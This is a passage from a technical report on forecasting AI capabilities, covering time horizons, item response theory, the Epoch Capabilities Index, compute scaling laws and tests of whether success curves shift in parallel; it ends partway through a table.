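The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR measured about 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes.

#### The forecast

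The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not force capability to rise steadily. To make a forecast, Ho and colleagues draw a straight line through the capabilities of the models that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, their conversion formula implies that the time horizon would double about every four months.

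The line reaches a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. They convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours at that capability, so these must be weeks of 168 hours. The forecast therefore amounts to roughly a year or more of full-time work. They call the forecast naive because a slowdown in compute or a larger contribution from AI to AI research would change the line's slope.

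The growth rate depends less on the choice of benchmarks than on the choice of period. In 100 repeats of the analysis with benchmarks dropped at random, 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the data do not determine what happens near 0%, where the tasks of most interest to forecasters lie.

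#### The test for acceleration

The estimated April 2024 acceleration described earlier came from fitting two joined straight lines to the record-setting models. The fit determines the break date and both slopes, and the break counts as an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated records in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, it detected the change within two or three months. The amount of noise affected the delay far more than the size of the acceleration did. In records without an acceleration, the false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, the second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of their chosen threshold of 2.

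### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now runs the method continuously as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combines 41 benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI warns that scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

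Scores on a single benchmark can change a lot over a few points of the index. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index of about 139 scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. A version of GPT-5 mini with an index only 3 points higher scored 19%. That same version scored 78% on a benchmark of school competition problems.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and another to record-setting models without that training. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6. At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every 4.3 months.

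To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around the line. It predicted that a record-setting model on 12 November 2026 would score 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out three days earlier and scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

All scores in the index come from one joint fit, so a model's score can change when other models get new results. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166, and its score was 169 by November. A forecaster should take all scores from the same edition of the index.

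Epoch AI also changed the fitting method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that estimates a range of plausible scores for each model, so models can be compared directly. For example, Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

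Epoch AI already uses such scores to convert differences in ability into differences in time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October *Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity benchmarks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

### From difficulty back to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) works with individual tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian and Moss do for METR's data. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each task, then converts the difficulties into human time.

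Liu and colleagues took their tasks from five collections. METR's original 170 tasks have known human completion times. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and Cybench contains challenges from hacking competitions. The other two are MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, and GDPval, which uses work from 44 occupations. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the combinations of model and task.

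They fitted the two-parameter model to all of these results together. Then, using only METR's tasks, they fitted a straight line relating estimated difficulty to the logarithm of human time, and the fit was close (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a doubling of human time corresponds to about 0.85 units. With this line they could estimate human time for any task in the other collections without timing anyone.

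Two of those collections include human data on task length that BRIDGE's estimates can be checked against. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's estimates rose from band to band, and they matched the bands better than estimates that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the task descriptions. For Cybench, the competitions had recorded the time to the first human solution, and 92% of BRIDGE's estimates fell within a factor of two of that time. But the estimates explained less than half of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.45), so they get the general level right but are much less reliable for a single task. This check also covered only challenges that at least one model had solved.

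To obtain a trend, Liu and colleagues took the most capable model from each two-month period and estimated how long a human would need for a task that the model would complete half the time. This 50% horizon doubled about every 6 months and reached roughly two hours for the best models of late 2025. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes and doubled every 6 or 7 months, as expected from a parallel shift.

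BRIDGE presents its result as independent confirmation of METR's trend. The result is only partly independent, because METR's human times determine the conversion from difficulty to time. If METR's human times for long tasks are too short, BRIDGE's horizons will be too short as well.

The link to METR's tasks also rests on little data. The newest model with results on them is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and BRIDGE places every later model using results from the other collections. Only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of all results at random and found that the new difficulty estimates still correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The estimates therefore seem robust to missing data in general, but random deletion affects all models about equally, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a few of the six linking models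 were unusually good at SWE-bench for their ability.

The slopes also differed between collections, at 3.9 for METR's tasks and 1.1 for GDPval. If a model has a 50% chance at a task, one more unit of ability raises that to 98% on METR's tasks and 75% on GDPval. Mertens and colleagues found the same contrast between software tasks and ordinary job tasks when they measured difficulty by human time.

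### Tasks that no model solves

If the three models in the invented example each attempt a new task D ten times and all thirty attempts fail, the results give only a lower limit on D's difficulty. A higher difficulty always fits better because it makes the failures more probable, so there is no maximum likelihood estimate. After ten failures in a row, the new model's true success rate is probably below 26%, which puts the difficulty of D above about 2, but it could be 3 or 30. Similarly, if every attempt succeeds, the results give only an upper limit.

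Analysts can estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has solved by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the estimate then reflects the assumption more than the data. Liu and colleagues instead dropped the Cybench challenges that no model had solved. Low scores can also make difficulty hard to estimate, and this problem is harder to notice. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still had low scores. If so, a forecast that relied on those difficulties would give dates that are too late.

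The method's most serious weakness for forecasting is that IRT cannot estimate the ability a task requires until some model has at least occasionally succeeded at it. Without that estimate, a forecaster can extend the trend in ability to predict when models will reach each level, but not when they will be able to do the task. Evaluators can still measure human time in these cases, because they can time people on a task that every model fails.

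Partial credit helps somewhat with tasks that no model can complete. Liu and colleagues split each machine-learning competition into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor and winning a medal. Models that never win medals can still differ on the first two. BRIDGE's estimates for valid entries ranged from under a minute to several hours, while most of its estimates for medals were between 4 and 64 hours. Even so, the difficulty of winning a medal can't be estimated from models' results until some model wins one. Other researchers try to predict a question's difficulty from its wording, which could give a first guess for tasks that no model can do.

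### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the scale

IRT estimates a model's ability at the tasks in the collection. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A different collection can change which model comes first. The Epoch index ranked Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Opus 4.5, while BRIDGE ranked them the other way round.

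Developers can also influence the scale by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which the leading companies had published results with recent ones those companies had ignored. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of average progress, but random splits often produced differences of that size.

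A more basic objection, made in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the Epoch index, as they do for IQ. When the fit includes older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only 0.6, though many users found the earlier step more impressive. The objection matters little for tasks and models within the range of the data, because stretching the scale would move abilities and difficulties together and leave the predicted scores unchanged. It matters for extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

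The essay applies the same doubt to the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth sped up by 90% in the index in April 2024 and by 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and treats the two results as consistent. The essay suggests that both measures may share an artefact, because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress really accelerated.

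### More than one ability

A one-number model makes systematic errors. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same scores, in which a general factor explained most of the differences and a second factor explained much of the rest. Burnham named the second factor "Claudiness" because it matches the Claude models' profile described earlier, along with a weakness in mathematics.

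Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software, at 167. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores corresponds to about five months of progress.

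The differences are much larger when human scores are included. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added published human scores to the data of Ho and colleagues, treating each group of people as another model. With all 38 benchmarks included, the method rated average people as more capable than experts in their own fields. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense puzzles, which are easy for humans and were hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. Because the method infers difficulty mainly from AI results, average people received a very high rating for solving the puzzles.

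The lab then removed eight such benchmarks, and the human groups fell into the expected order. Average people had a capability of 0.55, skilled people working outside their field 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled the experts. The lab extended the trend and expected AI to match the top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

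That interval is much too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human rating. The lab lists only two scores for top performers, one for the best player of GeoBench (a test of recognising places from images) and one for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GeoBench is also one of the benchmarks that the single scale predicts worst.

A four-axis version followed in August 2026. It uses multidimensional IRT, in which each model or group of people has several abilities and each benchmark gives them different weights:

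log-odds = weight₁ × ability₁ + … + weight₄ × ability₄ − difficulty

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Judging by the benchmarks that depend most on each ability, the abilities seem to represent performance on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The version with several abilities predicted held-out scores far better than the version with a single axis.

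When difficulty is split across four abilities, a harder task no longer corresponds to a model of a particular age. A task may be harder because it needs more scientific knowledge or because it needs more planning, and the best models may be improving at a different speed on each ability. By this analysis, they had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge. As agents, they were just reaching the level of skilled non-specialists and were projected to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were projected to reach the level of individual experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028.

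These dates are fragile. The data included only 6% of the possible scores, about six for each model or group, and different runs of the calculation at first found different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second assumption builds some of the expected progress into the estimates. Even then, four runs out of ten rated the human groups differently, which moved some of the dates by months and others by years. In those four runs, the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles.

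## Predicting success from training compute

Time horizons and item response theory both require test results from a finished model. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run wants to know beforehand what the model will be able to do. Scaling laws offer such a forecast because their input is training compute, which the developer chooses before training starts.

Generation here means training compute, not release date, so two models released on the same day belong to different generations if one used ten times the compute of the other. To get a date, a forecaster must also predict when someone will train a model with the required compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, so a tenfold increase would take about two and a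 half years. Training methods also improve during that time, so a law fitted to one year's methods tends to give dates that are too late. Size and release date can also change the success curve in different ways, as they did in the job tasks of Mertens and colleagues.

### From compute to loss to success

The first step of the usual procedure predicts the model's loss, its error in predicting text:

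loss = a × compute^(−b) + c

The forecaster fits a, b and c to the losses of small models. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Achiam, Adler and colleagues used a formula of this form to predict the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

The second step turns loss into success through an S-shaped curve:

log-odds of success = slope × (threshold loss − loss)

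The threshold is the loss at which a model succeeds half the time, and it is lower for harder tasks. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an explicit difficulty term in this curve. Since a model with lower loss has higher ability, the curve with this term is another form of ability minus difficulty.

In an invented example, compute is in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a = 1, b = 0.155, c = 1.7, and the slope is 10. The threshold is 2.400 for an easier task and 2.190 for a harder one.

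| Training compute | Loss | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.700 | 5% | 1% |
| 10²² | 2.400 | 50% | 11% |
| 10²³ | 2.190 | 89% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.043 | 97% | 81% |

The harder task needs ten times as much compute as the easier one to reach 50% success. Unlike in the report's first example, the diagonals are not constant. With ten times the compute needed for 50%, success rises to 89% on the easier task but only 81% on the harder one, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. In this model, a harder task has the same effect as a fixed increase in loss, but not the same effect as dividing compute by a fixed factor. A forecaster who assumed a fixed factor would expect high reliability on hard tasks too soon.

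Loss is a convenient intermediate step because it can be measured even in tiny models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found exceptions even then in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. At equal training loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones on a Chinese-language exam benchmark, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training affected scores on school mathematics problems.

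### Separate forecasts for easy and hard questions

A benchmark's average score mixes questions at very different points on their success curves. OpenAI dealt with this in 2023 by sorting the questions first. Achiam and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a program marks by running tests. They set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. They then predicted GPT-4's result on each bucket from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, using a formula that skips the loss:

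average of −ln(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

The predictions were good for most buckets. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. One possible reason is that the formula approaches a pass rate of 100% as compute grows, so it doesn't account for faulty questions or occasional mistakes. Xu and colleagues later tested a formula of the same shape on three benchmarks, and its predictions were off by 2.7 to 8.9 percentage points. With terms for lucky guesses and for a ceiling below 100%, the errors were between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

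The 15 omitted problems matter more to anyone forecasting new abilities. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the formula cannot use problems that small models never solve. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) shows the difficulty with two HumanEval problems and six small models, whose sizes are in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

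| Model size | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5% | 35% | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| Harder problem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

Between the fourth model and the sixth, the pass rate rose by 43 percentage points on the easier problem and by less than one on the harder, so an average of the two would barely reflect the progress on the harder problem. In log-odds, the gains were 1.9 and 2.6, which are roughly similar, as the interchangeability assumption requires. The evidence is weak, since a pass rate of 0.06% on the harder problem means one success in 1,600 attempts.

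Xu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company ByteDance took the sorting further. They trained nine models of the same design, with 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest one's scores. Each small model answered every question 100 times. They grouped questions by how their pass rates changed with model size, fitted a curve to each group, and set aside the groups with no usable trend. They then converted the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score for the whole benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the predictions were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at most. Four other methods had average errors between 3.10 and 5.29 points.

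This success is less useful for forecasting the frontier, because the conversion to a full score relies on existing models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, to show how scores on the whole benchmark relate to scores on the predictable part. Such models are available to a developer catching up with competitors but not to one training the most capable model so far. The method also gives each group its own rate of growth, so it does not treat making a question harder as equivalent to using an older model.

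### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

On some questions, more compute at first makes models worse. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and sorted the questions into ten groups by the weaker models' average score.

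On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose in a U shape as compute increased. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. Below a certain amount of compute, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score hardly moved. Beyond that point, scores on both groups improved and the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five other sets of questions.

They suggest that hard questions often contain a trap that only a fairly capable model would fall into. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then improve again.

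Part of the pattern could instead come from how the questions were sorted. If models become more confident as they grow, but for a while no better informed, their scores will fall on questions where their guesses tend to be wrong and rise on questions where their guesses tend to be right. Sorting questions by the weaker models' scores separates these two kinds. In either case, a harder question is not equivalent to an older model in this range of compute, because an older model may do better than a newer one on hard questions.

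Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the sudden rise using only results from models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extended both, and converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which a single S-curve missed. But the curves were polynomials, which can bend in any direction beyond the fitted data, and Wu and Lo chose their degrees to match the shapes they had seen. They also placed the threshold by eye after seeing the later results. A forecaster with results from only the weaker models could not be sure that a rise was coming.

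### Does a recent gain predict the next one?

If tasks differ in how fast models improve on them, a task that improves a lot from one model size to the next should also improve a lot at the following step. The essay *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2022, tested this on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. It compared each task's gain from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter model with its gain from the 7-billion-parameter model to DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The correlation was about zero, as it was for the subjects within MMLU and for the step from Gopher to its successor, Chinchilla. For three sizes of Google's PaLM, the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second.

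Readers objected that scores on single tasks are noisy because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The author answered that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the middle model has an unlucky score on a task, the first gain looks too small and the second too large, an example of regression to the mean. One reader replied that a correlation of zero might therefore mean a real signal was offsetting the noise.

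A short calculation supports that reply. Let V be the variance between tasks in the true gain per step, and N the variance of the noise in a single score. If each task's true gain is the same at both steps, then

correlation between successive gains = (V − N) ÷ (V + 2N)

The correlation is −0.5 when tasks have no true differences (V is zero), and zero when V equals N. Under the interchangeability assumption, every task gains the same amount of log-odds at each step, so V is zero and the correlation in log-odds should be −0.5. Repeating the analysis in log-odds again showed no correlation. If the calculation's conditions hold, tasks did differ in how fast models improved on them, by about as much as the noise in one score.

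Those conditions may not hold. Several readers pointed out that each task has its own S-curve with its own midpoint. Performance on a task may stay near random guessing during the first step and rise during the second, or rise first and then level off. Across many tasks, these cases can cancel out and leave no correlation, even without noise. Converting to log-odds should remove this effect, but only if the floor is 0%, and random guessing on MMLU scores 25%. A rough correction for the floor still showed no correlation. The jump from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters is also so large that it could cover most of a task's rise. The practical lesson for forecasters is to fit a curve through several model sizes, because the latest gain on one task has very little predictive value.

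### Ability scores in place of loss

Losses of models trained on different data are not comparable, and developers often keep them secret. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced loss with an ability score that anyone can compute from published benchmark results. They call the approach observational because it requires no training. With a single ability score, their two steps are

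ability = efficiency × log(compute) + starting level

log-odds of success = slope × ability − constant

Each model family, a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes, has its own efficiency and starting level. Each task has its own slope and constant, which are the same for every family. Families may therefore differ in how much ability they get from their compute, but two models of equal ability should succeed equally often on a given task. Because ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a harder task with the same slope requires a fixed multiple of the compute to reach the same success rate, unlike in the example with loss.

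Ruan and colleagues obtained the scores by applying principal component analysis to the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. This method finds the few combinations of benchmarks that best summarize the differences between models. The first combination, a general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three, all of which they used in their predictions, accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability followed the logarithm of compute closely (R² above 0.9).

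They tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting 30 stronger ones. The targets included BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, such as unscrambling words. Predictions from ability scores were much more accurate than predictions from compute. They also predicted GPT-4's results well from weaker models on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and found that September that the curves still predicted well for 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

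These tests show that ability predicts success on a new task, but not that ability itself can be predicted, since the researchers already had the stronger models' benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues tested both steps. They compared six ways to forecast the best models' benchmark scores from either compute or release date. Two fitted an S-curve directly to the scores. The other four used a straight line to predict a measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure was either Ruan and colleagues' general ability or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

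The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, with the models divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

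| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute in both two-step versions, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. When the researchers predicted scores directly from each model's known compute or release date, and included all models rather than only the best, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for date. Compute therefore helps distinguish models of different sizes, but date predicts frontier performance better. The ranking is uncertain because few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest therefore gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

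Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so Pimpale and colleagues had to use release date and Elo ratings for their actual forecasts. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 (a later section compares this with the results). They also predicted expert-level performance on the research tasks of RE-Bench, with a central date of December 2026 and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

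### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which show no progress over a wide range of compute and then improve sharply. If such jumps are real, they cannot be predicted from the results of small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps result from how the tasks are scored. Wu and Lo report that the jumps appear mainly on multiple-choice questions and on tasks that require an exact match.

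Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as models grow, the chance of a fully correct answer is that number to the tenth power, which rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Scoring each digit separately would show steady progress from the start.

Better scoring does not remove every jump. When Wu and Lo switched to their probability-based score, progress on questions in Persian became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Ruan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the early studies had too few models. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth S-curve looks like a jump. Ruan and colleagues filled in the curves with a larger set of models, and could often predict the rise from models that scored only slightly above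 chance.

A forecaster needs to know whether small models show measurable progress before a rise in success and how that progress translates into finished tasks, but doesn't need to settle whether the rise is truly sudden. The forecast still has to predict all-or-nothing success, because someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer gains nothing from eight correct digits.

### How often the fits fail

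In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how performance changed as loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, varied too much to tell, or improved suddenly.

The 39% reflects a strict standard. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that followed a clean S-curve with a long flat start would not count. This standard is reasonable for forecasting, because you can't tell from the flat start where the rise will begin.

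Small changes in the set-up also altered the trends. Two research groups trained models on the same text and gave them a test of common-sense questions. One group's scores went up and down, while the other's improved steadily. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer options. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training sets seemed better.

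More flexible methods improve on a fixed curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many public models to predict how accuracy will change. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. Such averages don't show how well a method predicts accuracy on hard tasks where all available models still score near zero.

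### Hints for tasks with no signal

When every small model scores near zero, many different S-curves fit about equally well. For example, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted the usual curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

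Their remedy is to make the same problems easier by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, and varying how much is shown. With half the words visible, models trained with about 10¹⁹ operations scored above 7% on school mathematics problems. Without hints, models in the same family scored near zero with up to about a thousand times as much compute.

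In its simplest form, their formula is

log-odds of success = β₁ × log(compute) + β₂ × hint level + constant

A hint reduces a task's difficulty, so the formula is the interchangeability assumption with compute in place of model generation. If the formula is right, combinations of compute and hint level that give the same accuracy should lie on parallel straight lines, and the measured ones roughly did. The researchers cite a similar result from Jones (2021), who found that a larger board in board games shifted the curve of performance against compute without changing its shape.

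The forecasting method fits the formula to small models at all hint levels, then uses it to predict the result for a large model with no hint. Across the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. For the Qwen2.5 model, the error fell from 88 points to 3.

This is the best evidence so far that difficulty and compute can be traded where unaided models show no signal. However, it concerns easier versions of the same problem, and a different, easier problem may require different skills. The forecasts were also less consistent than the median suggests. On the one model family built for scaling research, forecasts using the two kinds of hint had large errors in opposite directions when the target had more than ten times the compute, and averaging them cancelled much of the error. A third kind of hint, which blends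 in the predictions of a stronger model that has seen the solution, gave an average error of 3.3 points on that family, or 10.2 with only one training run at each level of compute. All the methods need worked solutions, so they cannot be used on unsolved problems, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried them on long agent tasks.

### Same pretraining, different abilities

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts, and into letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore have very different capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues fitted most of their curves to models from before this change, and warned that progress might be faster than they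 predicted.

A model's success also depends on the software around it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62% with the best public set-up. Training compute can't explain this difference, because the model was the same in both cases.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a score near the top of the range that models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after further training, rather than the average score. This suits a forecaster who wants to know what a skilled developer could achieve with a given budget. The estimate still depends on the training methods of its time, and better methods can raise the top of the range without more pretraining compute.

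## Testing whether successive success curves are parallel

If every new model's success curve has the same slope as the last one's, a forecaster only has to predict how far the curve will move. If the slope changes too, a forecaster can infer little about the 80% time horizon from a forecast of the 50% horizon. Analysts can test whether the slope changes because they already have results for dozens of models on the same tasks.

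### Three fits and two comparisons

The test starts with three versions of the success curve. Each version gives every model its own ability, and they differ only in the slope b:

log-odds of success = ability − b × log₂(human time)

- With a shared slope, b is the same for all models.
- With separate slopes, each model has its own b.
- With a drifting slope, b = b₀ + c × release date, so it changes steadily from one generation to the next.

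For 20 models, these versions need 1, 20 and 2 parameters, respectively, to describe the slope. Extra parameters improve the fit to the data used for fitting, partly by following its noise. The analyst therefore has to compare how well the versions predict results that were not used in the fit.

One way to compare the versions is to remove a whole task family, fit each version to the remaining tasks and predict the missing results. Removing single tasks would be too easy a test, because tasks in the same family are so similar.

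The other comparison leaves out later models. The analyst takes the slope from models released before some date, estimates a later model's ability from its results on short tasks alone, and predicts its results on long ones. This is closer to the forecaster's problem, because a shared slope could predict results on missing families well for 2025 models and still be wrong for 2027 models.

If the shared slope does better in both comparisons, one doubling time applies at every success rate, and the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon. With a fivefold gap between the two horizons and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay is log₂(5) × 3.6, or about eight months. If separate slopes do better, models differ in how quickly their success falls with task length, but without a trend. The forecast for 50% success hardly changes, but the delay becomes a range,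 such as 7 to 12 months for gaps between fourfold and tenfold. If the drifting slope does better, there is no single doubling time, and the forecaster has to extrapolate ability and slope separately.

### Held-out families in METR's data

Barry made the first comparison of shared and separate slopes for METR in March 2026. For each pair of a model and a task family, Barry fitted the curves without that model's attempts at the family, then predicted those attempts. The shared slope predicted best of all the curves tried, by both squared error and likelihood. Barry had first tried pulling each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions improved as the pull got stronger. A full pull would give every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian later found the same advantage for a shared slope on 11 of 12 measures.

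Noise in the separate slope estimates could explain this result even if the true slopes differ. Suppose models' true slopes differ by 10%, but we can only estimate each slope to within 20%. Using one slope for all models then gives better predictions than estimating each slope separately.

This noise would affect a drifting slope much less, because the drift adds only one parameter across all models. Barry's comparison did not include a drifting slope or hold out later models, so it supports using a shared slope to measure today's models but is only indirect evidence about the next generation.

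### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues tested for drift using ordinary job tasks. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks by occupation and had GPT-5 write short, self-contained assignments from them. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to an assignment, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the assignment would take a person. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The data contain 60,845 ratings.

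The researchers compared models from 2023 and 2024 with models from 2025. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 per tenfold increase in human time in one group and by 0.28 in the other, so the two curves are almost exactly parallel. The estimated difference between the slopes was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.025, so a difference of more than about a fifth of the slope is unlikely. The slopes also stayed nearly equal when only answers of at least average human quality counted as successes.

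A second test allowed the slope of the best models to change continuously with release date. The estimated flattening was 0.027 a year (standard error 0.031), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the 95% interval extends to about 0.09 a year. Two years at that rate would remove more than half of a slope of about 0.3. The data are therefore consistent with a parallel shift, but they don't rule out a change in slope large enough to matter in a long forecast.

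Model size had a different effect, with a slope of 0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and 0.23 for smaller ones. The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers controlled for release date. The table shows success rates calculated from their fitted coefficients.

| Human time | Smaller models | Larger models | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
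| 10 minutes | 63% | 73% | 63% | 71% |
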